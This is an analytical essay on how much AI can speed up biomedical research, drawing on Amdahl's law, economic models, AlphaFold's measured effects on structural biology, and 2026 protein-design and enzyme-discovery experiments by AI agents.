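The drugs in the imaginary industry are independent of one another. Real discoveries often build on earlier ones, and then reducing latency has a lasting effect, not one that fades after four years. If researchers can design a better drug only after seeing how patients respond to the previous one, a 12-year route allows four generations of drugs in 48 years, while an 8-year route allows six. Cystic fibrosis treatment developed partly in this way, and Trikafta includes the earlier drug ivacaftor.

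If a laboratory experiment takes a week and the team needs each result to choose the next experiment, it can complete at most 52 rounds a year. Testing more samples in each round doesn't raise that limit, so it is a poor substitute for faster experiments. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* argues for cutting experiments from weeks to days or minutes, so that researchers can trace the cause of a result sooner and understand the biology better.

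Amodei accepts this, but his forecast still holds if few major discoveries depend on one another and if the dependent ones need only a few rounds.

### The economists' version

Economists instead ask how much progress a given research budget buys. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models this as depending on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how much a weak task holds back the rest.

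The last of these is a number, θ, that decides what kind of average to take over the tasks. For two equally important tasks with outputs a and b, the rate of progress is proportional to

[(a^θ + b^θ) / 2]^(1/θ)

If both outputs start at 1 and one then grows without limit, progress also grows without limit when θ = 1, because it is the ordinary average of the two. When θ = −1, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, progress is the harmonic mean and can never more than double. Jones reports that an earlier study he co-authored, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, found a value of about −1 for the median field. That study looked at differences between people on a team, though, so the value for AI could be different.

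About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if all of that third became infinitely productive and θ were −1, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from moving the money saved to the tasks that people still do. If AI could improve only half of the non-labour inputs, because it can't replace a microscope or a building, the factor would be 1.44.

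Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. Jones finds that a tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least about half of human research tasks, however capable it is. If it took over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are today to reach that gain. If it took over 80%, they would have to become only about 10 times as productive. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not bring a tenfold gain if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

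Academic biology may be close to that threshold. In the eight researchers' projects, desk work other than ethics approval and publication took about half the time. Jones expects smaller gains in drug development, where experiments make up a large share of the work.

The model also leaves out delays that money can't shorten, which matter a great deal in biology. In the model, a research team can get more out of a slow task by spending more on it. That works if the task is slow because there are too few technicians. But if it is slow because a tumour takes months to grow, extra money buys more tumours without making any of them grow faster. Jones's factors are therefore better read as gains in how much research gets done than in how quickly each experiment finishes.

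One bottleneck can also contain others. Jones points out that people depend on many organs, so a large increase in healthy lifespan would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and much else. If progress were rapid on only one of these, people would still die of the others.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, use Jones's argument to interpret what followed AlphaFold. They suggest that when AI makes one input to research very cheap, "slower-moving complements" may still hold back the later stages. They call clinical trials a formidable bottleneck and doubt that even vast improvements in earlier stages would guarantee large health gains in the short to medium run.

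### Fewer steps, and more at once

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps. The strongest argument for the rapid path is that a good decision can remove a step altogether, along with its waiting time. One of the eight researchers admitted that a project had spent 12 months on experiments to optimise the wrong thing. Robots could have finished those experiments sooner, but a better choice at the start would have made the experiments unnecessary.

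Suppose the illustrative project with 20% waiting consists of repeated rounds of planning, testing and waiting, and better choices halve the number of rounds. The remaining time for every step, including waiting, then halves, and the speed-up rises from 4.5 times to 9.1 times. Removing 55% of the rounds would raise it to ten times. More than 90% of drugs fail after they enter human trials, so drug development certainly has rounds that better choices could remove.

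This reply holds only if AI is good at choosing what to test, and the eight researchers found the estimates least believable for forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Their answers don't settle the matter, because they were about how much faster AI could do these tasks. An AI that took as long as a person but chose better would save a lot of time later. The researcher with the wasted year was unsure that an AI of human ability would have avoided the mistake, and added that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do.

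Better methods can also shorten waits that seem unavoidable. Biologists often copy DNA by growing it in the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes. McCarty suggests switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, or finding ways to copy DNA without living cells.

The other part of the reply is to run projects in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI agents, also discusses a later result, Gustafson's law from 1988. Gustafson argued that people with more processors tend to take on more work in the same time, instead of finishing the old work sooner. The paper predicts that AI agents will help in this way with routine tasks, but not with the parts of a job that are new and need human judgement.

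Parallel work can even shorten the wait for a result when nobody knows which of many ideas is right. If each idea takes a year to test and has a one in ten chance of working, testing them one after another takes ten years on average to find one that works. Testing 30 at once gives a 96% chance of at least one success within the first year. Millions of copies of an AI could supply the ideas, but each test still needs cells or animals, equipment and often people. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how AI systems could get laboratory capacity by ordering experiments from outside laboratories as they would any other online service.

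The remaining limits are how many rounds must happen in order and how long each one takes. At one year per drug, the "few tries" that Amodei allows for would fit comfortably into a decade, but at the eight years per round that Narasimhan forecasts, only one would.

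## What AlphaFold changed in five years

AlphaFold lets us compare this arithmetic with a real case. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which made one step of biological research, working out the shape of a protein, tens of thousands of times faster and left most other steps unchanged. The advance surprised most of the field, so researchers had not rearranged their work beforehand. This makes it what economists call a natural experiment, and it is the best one so far for AI in biology because AlphaFold2 does a single well-defined job and public archives record what scientists did before and after its release.

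### A problem that suited AI

Biologists can cheaply read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene. Finding the folded shape by experiment is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out its shape from the pattern of scattered rays. One structure can take months or years and cost about $100,000. According to Hill and Stein, researchers solved about 130,000 different structures in half a century, less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequence is known.

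AlphaFold had a very good set of examples to learn from. Since the 1990s, structural biologists who wanted to publish have had to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so DeepMind had decades of solved structures in a standard format. It also had hundreds of millions of protein sequences from different species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they tend to evolve together, so comparing the sequences of related proteins gives clues about which parts lie close together.

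A predicted protein structure gives a position in space for each part of the protein, and predictions can be tested fairly. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP have asked teams to predict structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. A score of 90 out of 100 counted as equal to an experiment. Up to 2016, the winners' average rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

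Few problems in medicine come with as much clean data as AlphaFold had. The nearest equivalent for drugs is the record of which ones worked in patients, and Norstella counted only 10,954 programmes over a decade.

### What a predicted shape leaves out

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) divides structural biology into questions about what fold a protein has, how it moves as it works, and how it fits together with other molecules. AlphaFold2 mainly answered the first. It typically shows a protein in one default state, although many proteins do their job by changing shape.

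AlphaFold2 also could not show how an ordinary drug attaches to its target. John Jumper led the AlphaFold team, shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He explained in Machine Learning Street Talk's interview *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that AlphaFold2 accepted only proteins, so nobody could enter a small drug molecule. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind presented in May 2024, can also handle drugs and DNA.

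AlphaFold is also not sensitive to changes in single amino acids, Jumper said on Google DeepMind's podcast (*AlphaFold*, 2025). This gap matters for inherited diseases such as cystic fibrosis, whose most common mutation removes one amino acid. Even AlphaFold's confident predictions contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position.

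A protein's shape also doesn't reveal its function, though it can help researchers find it. One of Jumper's examples is midnolin, a human protein that almost nobody had studied. Geneticists had noticed that when cells make less midnolin, they stop clearing away certain other proteins, but nobody knew how midnolin recognised them. Researchers ran AlphaFold on midnolin paired with each of about 500 candidates. In about 40% of the pairs, AlphaFold predicted that midnolin would grip a piece of its partner like a clamp. In the laboratory, the researchers then removed that piece from about ten of the partners. Nine were no longer cleared away. The tenth was still partly cleared until they also removed a second piece that AlphaFold had marked. AlphaFold supplied the mechanism, but geneticists had raised the question, and researchers still needed experiments to prove the answer.

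### Experiments continued

Hill and Stein found no fall in the rate at which researchers deposited experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank after AlphaFold's release in 2021, which suggests that AlphaFold has not replaced experiments. Their count covered 2017 to early 2024 and left out bulk duplicates and COVID proteins. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing such structures at about the same rate. There was also little sign that experimenters as a whole had moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

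Hill and Stein suggest two reasons why scientists still determine protein structures by experiment. Scientists who have spent their careers learning a difficult method, many of them with tenure, may keep using it after it has lost much of its value. Experiments can also show things a prediction can't, such as the shape a protein takes while bound to a particular drug. The steady rate of publication in top journals is only modest evidence for the second explanation, since the reviewers are presumably often structural biologists too.

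AlphaFold did change how researchers determine protein structures experimentally. X-ray measurements lack part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, so researchers usually start from a similar structure as a template. Before AlphaFold, they needed a close relative that had already been solved, which as a rule of thumb shares at least 30% of its sequence with the new protein. Among proteins with no measurable similarity to any solved one, just under half of the X-ray structures relied on a template before the release, and that share rose by 21 percentage points afterward. By early 2024, more than half of the templates used for proteins without a solved relative were AlphaFold predictions.

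Mohnen and Gans take a different approach to the same archive, comparing how deposits changed for proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence along their whole length and for proteins that it predicts poorly. On this measure, AlphaFold raised deposits for a protein predicted confidently throughout by 41%, and further work on proteins that already had a structure by 64%. First structures of previously unsolved proteins did not become more common, and those that appeared tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins. Researchers deposited more structures of proteins in new states or attached to other molecules, and fewer with unfamiliar folds.

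The 41% rise is consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total because it is a difference between proteins, and moving effort from one protein to another doesn't change the total. Mohnen and Gans worry about how this will affect later AI systems, which will learn from the same archive. The archive is gaining detail about familiar kinds of protein, while its coverage of unfamiliar ones is growing more slowly.

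### More research on proteins that had no structure

Hill and Stein's main test covers everyone who might use a protein structure, not just structural biologists. They used SwissProt, a catalogue of about 570,000 proteins, including nearly all human ones, in which expert curators list the important papers on each protein. Only 8% of these proteins had an experimental structure before July 2021. AlphaFold's predictions added little for this solved group, but for most of the rest, the unsolved group, they were the first structural models anyone could look up.

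Hill and Stein used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how fast the number of papers grew for solved and unsolved proteins after AlphaFold's release. The growth of the solved group stands in for what would have happened to the unsolved group without AlphaFold, since protein research might have grown anyway. They compared growth rates rather than totals because scientists had always preferred the solved proteins, which averaged 9 to 18 times as many papers each.

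This works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but they followed roughly the same trend from 2017 until the release.

After the release, the number of papers on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to solved ones, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the relative rise had reached 35 to 40%. The count excludes papers that report a structure, so it reflects other work, such as finding out what a protein does. The relative rise came later but was larger for papers on how proteins interact, how genes produce them and how they relate to disease, at 60 to 100% in 2024.

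One of these papers came from the laboratory of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies fertilisation in zebrafish. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold provided a structure for Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea. Jumper says there are about 2,000 known proteins on the surface of sperm. Testing each one experimentally would have taken a year and $100,000, so nobody would have tried a full search, which would have cost $200 million.

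### How much of this is extra research?

We can't tell from a relative rise whether scientists did more research in total. Solved proteins attract far more papers each than unsolved ones, but there are so few of them that the two groups' totals are similar. Suppose each group starts with 100 papers a year. All three outcomes in this example would count as a relative rise of about 20%.

| | Papers on solved proteins | Papers on unsolved proteins | Total |
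|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both groups grow | 110 | 132 | 242 |
| Attention only shifts | 91 | 109 | 200 |
| Both groups shrink | 80 | 96 | 176 |

Hill and Stein describe their result as a change in the direction of research. A shift alone could be valuable if the neglected proteins are more promising, but it would not show that biology had sped up.

It is also hard to say how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. Hill and Stein found that by 2024 about 2% of all the protein papers cited it, and that the rate was about 50% higher for papers on unsolved proteins. That difference is what we would expect if AlphaFold contributed to the shift, but both rates are low. If the 35% rise in 2024 consisted entirely of extra papers that AlphaFold made possible, they would make up about a quarter of that year's papers on unsolved proteins, yet only 2 to 3% of the papers on unsolved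 proteins cite it. Hill and Stein suggest that many scientists may look up a structure without citing the source. Others may build on a paper that used AlphaFold, and part of the rise could have another cause.

To deal with this, Hill and Stein also compared short unsolved proteins on either side of 15 amino acids, the length below which DeepMind published no predictions. Research on those with a prediction grew much faster, but the plausible range for the difference in 2024 is 2 to 200 times. This suggests that AlphaFold had some effect, but the range is too wide to estimate its size with any precision. The main estimate fell to between 7 and 17% when they also counted a protein as solved if it had even a fairly distant solved relative.

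### Drug testing did not follow

ChEMBL, a public database, collects published tests of which small molecules bind to which proteins. The results are concentrated on a very small share of proteins. The serotonin transporter, on which many antidepressants act, has 16,113 results, while 99% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's sample had none between 2017 and 2024.

Hill and Stein applied the same method to these tests and found no significant shift towards unsolved proteins in the three years after AlphaFold's release. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Drug companies also do much of this testing themselves and never publish it, so ChEMBL would not contain any secret projects they started in 2022 on proteins with newly predicted structures.

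Hill and Stein doubt that structural biologists had already solved most of the proteins worth targeting. They point to a US National Institutes of Health programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins. Approved drugs target only about 15% of those. Hill and Stein think it more likely that a protein's shape isn't enough to start a drug project. Before chemists spend money on testing molecules, someone has to show what the protein does and that it plays a part in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. The growth in basic research papers suggests that more of this work is now under way.

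### Patents and clinical papers

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report from the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation, analyses 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures to study scientists and their papers. It uses citations to identify work that builds on AlphaFold2, then compares that work with ordinary structural biology and with other recent advances in the field. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the method, the analysis and the report.

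| Outcome, compared with ordinary structural biology | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | Not applicable | 2.5% more | 5.1% more (borderline) |
| Research related to disease | No more likely | 9.3% more | 5.0% more |
| Citations in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Citations in patents | More likely | More likely | More likely |

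Google DeepMind (2025) reports the doubling of clinical citations in its own account of AlphaFold's first five years. That figure applies to papers. The study detected no rise in clinical citations for scientists who adopted AlphaFold, though one would expect a rise if adopting it made their work more useful to doctors. The study might have missed a small rise, because only 267 of the papers directly linked to AlphaFold were clinical publications by March 2025.

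The rise in patent citations is more consistent, at 23 to 34%. But other recent advances in structural biology, including some that did not use AI, showed similar gains. On this evidence, AlphaFold has been about as useful to inventors as other good new techniques, but many more people use it.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45 to 49% more experimental structures, and that these tend to be less like known ones. These results are hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures stayed flat, and with Mohnen and Gans's finding that unfamiliar folds became rarer. The most likely reason is who adopts AlphaFold. Ambitious and well-funded scientists may take up a new tool early, and they might have produced more, and more unusual, structures without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers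 on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but say they can't rule it out. Comparing proteins instead of researchers avoids the problem, because whether a protein has a prediction doesn't depend on who adopts AlphaFold. I would therefore give Mohnen and Gans more weight on whether AlphaFold widened the search for new structures.

### Jumper's five or ten per cent

The best-known estimate of AlphaFold's overall effect comes from Jumper himself. He appears to have first given it in a 2024 TIME profile, where he said he was proudest of "making all of structural biology five or ten per cent faster". In the November 2025 podcast, he said "maybe we've made it 10% faster overall".

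Both times he was talking about structural biology, which he called a "slice of biology", not biology or medicine as a whole. He gave no calculation, so the figure is an informed impression. His claim was also about speed, not cost or the number of discoveries.

The estimate of a 5 to 10% speedup can be right even though AlphaFold turns a year's work into five or ten minutes and, as Jumper added in the TIME profile, often lets biologists skip one or two years of work. By Amdahl's law, if a field gets 5 to 10% faster when one task shrinks to almost nothing, that task must have taken only about 5 to 9% of the field's time. This is plausible if, as Hill and Stein found, most experimenters still need to do their experiments.

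Finding protein structures is an even smaller share of drug development. Jumper often points out that a protein structure costs about $100,000, while developing a drug costs about $1 billion. A project that needed ten structures would spend only 0.1% of its budget on them. He thinks the hardest part is that researchers don't understand biology well enough to know which proteins to target.

### Too little effect, or too little time?

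AlphaFold's record can be read as a warning against expecting AI to transform medicine quickly. DeepMind solved a 50-year-old problem and released the answers for free, and biologists began using them at once. Fortune (2025) reports that many graduate students now learn AlphaFold as a standard tool. Yet early drug testing did not visibly change. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill said that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully change the pace of drug discovery.

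The other reading is that five years is too short a time and AlphaFold2 is too narrow a tool. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, offers both explanations for what he calls a "moderate and mixed" effect on applied work.

It is too early to draw conclusions from the lack of approved drugs based on AlphaFold's new structures. Even saquinavir, the first HIV protease inhibitor, took six years from the publication of its target's structure in 1989 to FDA approval in 1995. That was fast, because researchers already knew that the virus depended on this protein and regulators were hurrying in response to the AIDS epidemic. Six years from the release of AlphaFold's structures in July 2021 would be mid-2027, and the more usual 10 to 15 years would end between 2031 and 2036.

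Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the flat drug-testing figures. Chemists can test molecules against a protein long before regulators could approve a drug, and three years should have been enough for at least some of that work to be published. Lack of time explains the figures only if biologists first have to learn what the new proteins do. In that case, the delay is itself evidence for the gradual path, because biologists still have to do slow experiments in cells and animals even though structures are now easy to get.

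The point about narrowness is harder to dismiss. AlphaFold2 couldn't model how an ordinary drug binds to a protein, and AlphaFold 3, which can, arrived only months before Hill and Stein's data end. Richardson expects larger effects from tools that handle several related tasks and connect to automated laboratories. The kind of AI agent Amodei describes would also plan the experiments that show what an unknown protein does.

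The AlphaFold record is strong evidence about single-task tools and much weaker evidence about agents. It also bears on Amodei's claim that the rest of progress "mostly follows" from major discoveries, since AlphaFold closely resembles one of those discoveries. After three years, basic research had followed but drug testing had not. If the delay is only because researchers are still learning what the proteins do, tests of drugs against them should begin to rise in the data for 2025 to 2027. If papers keep increasing while tests stay flat, it will be much harder to explain the gap by the short time span.

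## AI systems that design proteins and look for discoveries

AlphaFold is a tool that predicts a protein's shape on request. By 2026 general AI models could run such tools themselves, and AI companies were testing how agents handled a whole research project. In some tests the agents had a clear goal, such as designing a protein that binds to a chosen target, and in others they searched data for something nobody had noticed.

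Agents might do familiar work faster, choose better questions and experiments than people would, or help people understand something new about living things. Speeding up desk work alone soon stops helping much, because the other steps still take as long as before (Amdahl's law). Amodei's forecast therefore depends mostly on better choices and new discoveries.

### How a protein design run works

Many modern medicines work by binding to a target and blocking or activating it. The AI companies have mostly designed minibinders, small proteins meant to bind tightly to a target.

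A run starts when someone chooses a target, such as TNFα, an immune protein that triggers inflammation. The designer picks a patch on its surface for the binder to grip. A program such as RFdiffusion generates possible shapes for the binder, and another program proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into each shape. The designer checks the results with a co-folding model, which predicts the structure of the binder and the target together, then ranks the candidates, improves the best ones and repeats the cycle.

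All of this happens on a computer. A laboratory then makes the chosen proteins and measures whether they stick to the target. The hit rate is the share of tested designs that stick.

Laboratories also measure how tightly each hit binds. They express this as the dissociation constant, K_D, which is the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached. If there is much more binder than target, the share of the target occupied at a concentration c is

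share occupied = c / (c + K_D)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_D of 10 nanomolar occupies half of the target molecules, but one with a K_D of 1,000 nanomolar occupies only 1%. Both may count as hits, but a drug that binds more tightly can work at a lower dose, which makes side effects less likely.

### Claude's binders

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) described a test of two versions of Claude, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff chose 16 targets, most of them standard test cases for protein design. They reported results for 15, because the other protein clumped and gave no clear result.

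Claude's task was to design 30 binders for each target. It chose where on the target the binders should attach, decided which specialised programs to run, improved the designs over several rounds and picked the final candidates. The programs were all public and already used by protein designers. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

| Model | Way of working | Time | Computing limit, in hours on one chip | Designs that bound |
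|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview | All targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | A separate session for each target | 24 hours | 2,500 per target | 35.1% |

Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets. For at least six targets, it found a binder with a K_D below 10 nanomolar. Anthropic, citing a public database of earlier results, says 10 to 15% of designs typically bind.

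The higher hit rate in the separate sessions may show that Claude does better when it concentrates on one target. But those sessions also had more computing time for each target. A joint session divided 12,500 hours among at least 13 targets, or less than 1,000 hours each on average. The separate sessions also included two targets that the joint ones left out.

Anthropic's staff gave no scientific advice during a session. They approved requests for access, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs. But they had written a prompt of about 30,000 tokens beforehand, probably more than 20,000 words, so the run still drew on a good deal of human expertise. They have published the prompt, so other laboratories can use it without repeating that work.

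Hit rates ranged from 0 to 90% across targets. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy certain other proteins, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40%, compared with 3.7% for the people who entered a 245-entry design competition run by Adaptyv Bio. Its top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner. On TNFα, which the drug Humira blocks, Opus 4.8 found several binders and Mythos Preview found none, although Mythos Preview is the more capable model. Anthropic does not know why. Neither model produced a confirmed binder for a large, flexible bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives binders few places to attach.

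The experiment is good evidence that Claude can speed up the design work. Running the specialised programs usually takes an expert days or weeks, and Claude did it in one or two days. The laboratory tests still took weeks. If an expert needs four weeks to design a set of binders and a laboratory needs four weeks to test them, cutting the design stage to two days shortens the round from 56 days to 30, making it 1.9 times as fast. Throughput could increase by more, because one person could start runs on 15 targets at once.

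Claude may also have chosen well among the possible designs. At a hit rate of 12.5%, a laboratory has to test eight designs on average to find one binder, compared with about three at 35%. But Anthropic did not compare Claude with a fixed program that ran the same specialised models in a standard order and with the same amount of computing. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the hit rate came from Claude's decisions and how much from good tools and thousands of hours of computing.

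A smaller test in the same announcement shows another way to save time. After making a molecule, chemists need to confirm that it is the right one and that it is pure. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files from a contract laboratory. Working on both tasks at once, Claude returned an analysis of the molecule's hydrogen atoms in 23 minutes and a purity figure of 96.4% in 19 minutes, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. Claude was not faster at the hydrogen analysis, which took the laboratory only about two minutes of hands-on work per molecule, according to its records. But the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, because its staff handle one molecule at a time and other work comes up in between. An AI that is always available can remove this kind of waiting, which is part of the delay in research.

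### OpenAI's more independent designer

Claude ran design tools that other people had built. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported instead on whether a general model can work out a protein's shape by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five targets. For one, the model first proposed how a designed protein might interact with the target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). In the laboratory round, specialised models supplied the final sequences and chose which designs to test. Onava, a protein company, tested 322 designs and found that 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

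| Step | Anthropic's experiment | OpenAI's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Anthropic's staff | OpenAI supplied five targets |
| Choose where to grip it | Claude | GPT-6.2 |
| Generate the binder's shape | Specialised models run by Claude | GPT-6.2, writing its own code |
| Choose the amino acids | Specialised models run by Claude | Specialised models |
| Pick the designs to test | Claude, using specialised models | Specialised models |
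| Make the proteins and measure binding | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience | Onava |

OpenAI had more success when its models rewrote parts of antibodies that already worked. An antibody is an immune protein that binds its target with several loops. Of 182 designs with new loops for six small antibodies, 70% bound their targets. Of 272 fragments based on five antibodies used as medicines, 66% still bound their targets. These rates are much higher partly because the models started from molecules known to fold and bind.

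In a computer test of designing proteins around a required piece of structure, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists several limits that OpenAI acknowledges, including that the models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence and may have memorised some of the benchmark answers.

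The main advance is flexibility. Scientists can describe the position or shape they want in plain language, and the model can write new code for the request, whereas a specialised program can usually do only what its makers built it to do. If general models keep improving at this, researchers will not have to wait for someone to build and train a tool for each new kind of design problem.

### Why the hit rates cannot be ranked

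GPT-6.2 had the harder task, because it had to produce the shapes without the specialised models that Claude could use. The rates of 35% for Claude and 11% for GPT-6.2 therefore don't mean that Claude designs proteins three times as well.

The targets also differed. Both companies tried VEGF-A, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, but more than half of OpenAI's hits were on its fifth target, IL-17A. oaoage gives 18 hits for that protein and only one for TrkA. An overall hit rate depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard targets. Suppose a system succeeds with 50% of its designs on easy targets and 5% on hard ones. Its overall rate is 32% if 60% of its designs are for easy targets, but 14% if only 20% are.

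Laboratories can also set different limits for what counts as binding, and some of Claude's hits bound weakly. Its three binders for BBF-14, an artificial protein that designers use as a difficult test, had K_D values ranging from below one micromolar to the micromolar range. A binder with a K_D of one micromolar or more is at least 100 times weaker than one with a K_D of 10 nanomolar.

Anthropic's baseline of 10 to 15% has the same problem, because it averages over many teams, targets and years. RFdiffusion's developers reported 19% in their original paper, according to 凤凰网, so a careful team with one good program could already beat the average. The comparison with the competition entries for RBX1 is more informative because everyone had the same target. A proper comparison would also give human experts the same computing power, let them submit the same number of designs and have one laboratory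 test all the designs.

### From a binder to a drug

A protein can bind to its target without changing what the target does. It can also bind to other proteins, break down in the body or provoke the immune system. OpenAI leaves tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety for later. Anthropic notes that minibinders are not a standard type of drug, and that even for standard types, a tight binder is only the first step.

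Both companies also started with the target already chosen. Several of the proteins, including TNFα, PD-L1 and VEGF-A, are targets of drugs that doctors have prescribed for years. A new binder for one of them might become a better drug, but designing it doesn't show which other proteins are worth targeting. A higher hit rate in the laboratory therefore won't prevent Phase II failures caused by poorly chosen targets.

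Even so, these experiments go further than AlphaFold2 did. A biologist who suspects that a protein causes a disease could ask an agent for a binder and use it to block the protein in cells, even if the binder never becomes a medicine. If the cells recover, that is evidence that the protein causes the disease. Cheap binders could therefore help with the slow work of finding out what proteins do, although people or robots would still have to run the experiments.

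### A search through the DNA of viruses

Designing a binder is a task with a known goal, but Amodei's argument depends on AI also finding things nobody asked for. Anthropic set up a biology group and laboratory in spring 2026 to attempt this. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented the first result in September.

Many of biology's best tools began with someone noticing an oddity in nature. The standard method of copying DNA relies on an enzyme from a bacterium that lives in a Yellowstone hot spring. CRISPR was first noticed as a strange series of repeats in bacterial DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that databases now hold billions of protein sequences and double every four years. Conventional programs search them for features that people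 have specified in advance, so they miss unexpected ones. Human experts can spot these, but they can't read billions of sequences.

Anthropic's team gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single instruction, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. RNA is a relative of DNA that cells use to carry genetic instructions. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks.

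In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes a search that AI agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them and filed 19 reports for people to read.

One report came from a side investigation by an AI agent. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme's gene, the agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The enzyme belongs to a family found in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a DNA sequence about 200 letters long. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

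ART resembles CRISPR in having an array of repeats. A CRISPR array encodes many RNA guides, each of which leads a cutting protein to matching DNA. Scientists can choose which gene to edit by supplying their own guide. ART might also use a set of interchangeable RNAs, but it has none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

Constantin reports that laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists showed that the array produces several different short RNAs. In existing data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the team also found that up to 8% of the virus's RNA came from the array fifteen minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something useless. But the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic hopes it may be useful because it resembles a handful of known systems with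 the same features, all of which can cut, copy or paste DNA.

People chose the type of enzyme and the database, wrote the brief, built the software in which the agents worked, and did the laboratory tests. The agents' one choice that matters for Amodei's argument was to follow up a pattern that was not on any list of features to look for. This is modest evidence that AI can recognise a promising question within a field that people have chosen for it.

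### Who noticed the pattern first

Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Manney (2026), in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, quotes Anthropic's more limited claim that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene. A researcher in Copenhagen disputes this and claims to have described the pattern first, in unpublished doctoral work.

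If the researcher is right, the finding is weaker evidence that AI can find things people miss. It would still suggest that agents can quickly find things that only one specialist knew about. That could be useful, because unpublished findings help few other scientists. Whoever is right, neither side has shown what ART does, which is the larger gap in the result.

Research on another reverse transcriptase has produced the kind of new understanding that ART has yet to provide. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes DRT10, a system that protects bacteria against viruses. The paper shows that the system's enzyme uses a particular RNA to make repetitive DNA, and identifies which features of the RNA determine the repeats. It also links the system to the origin of telomerase, the enzyme that maintains the ends of our chromosomes.

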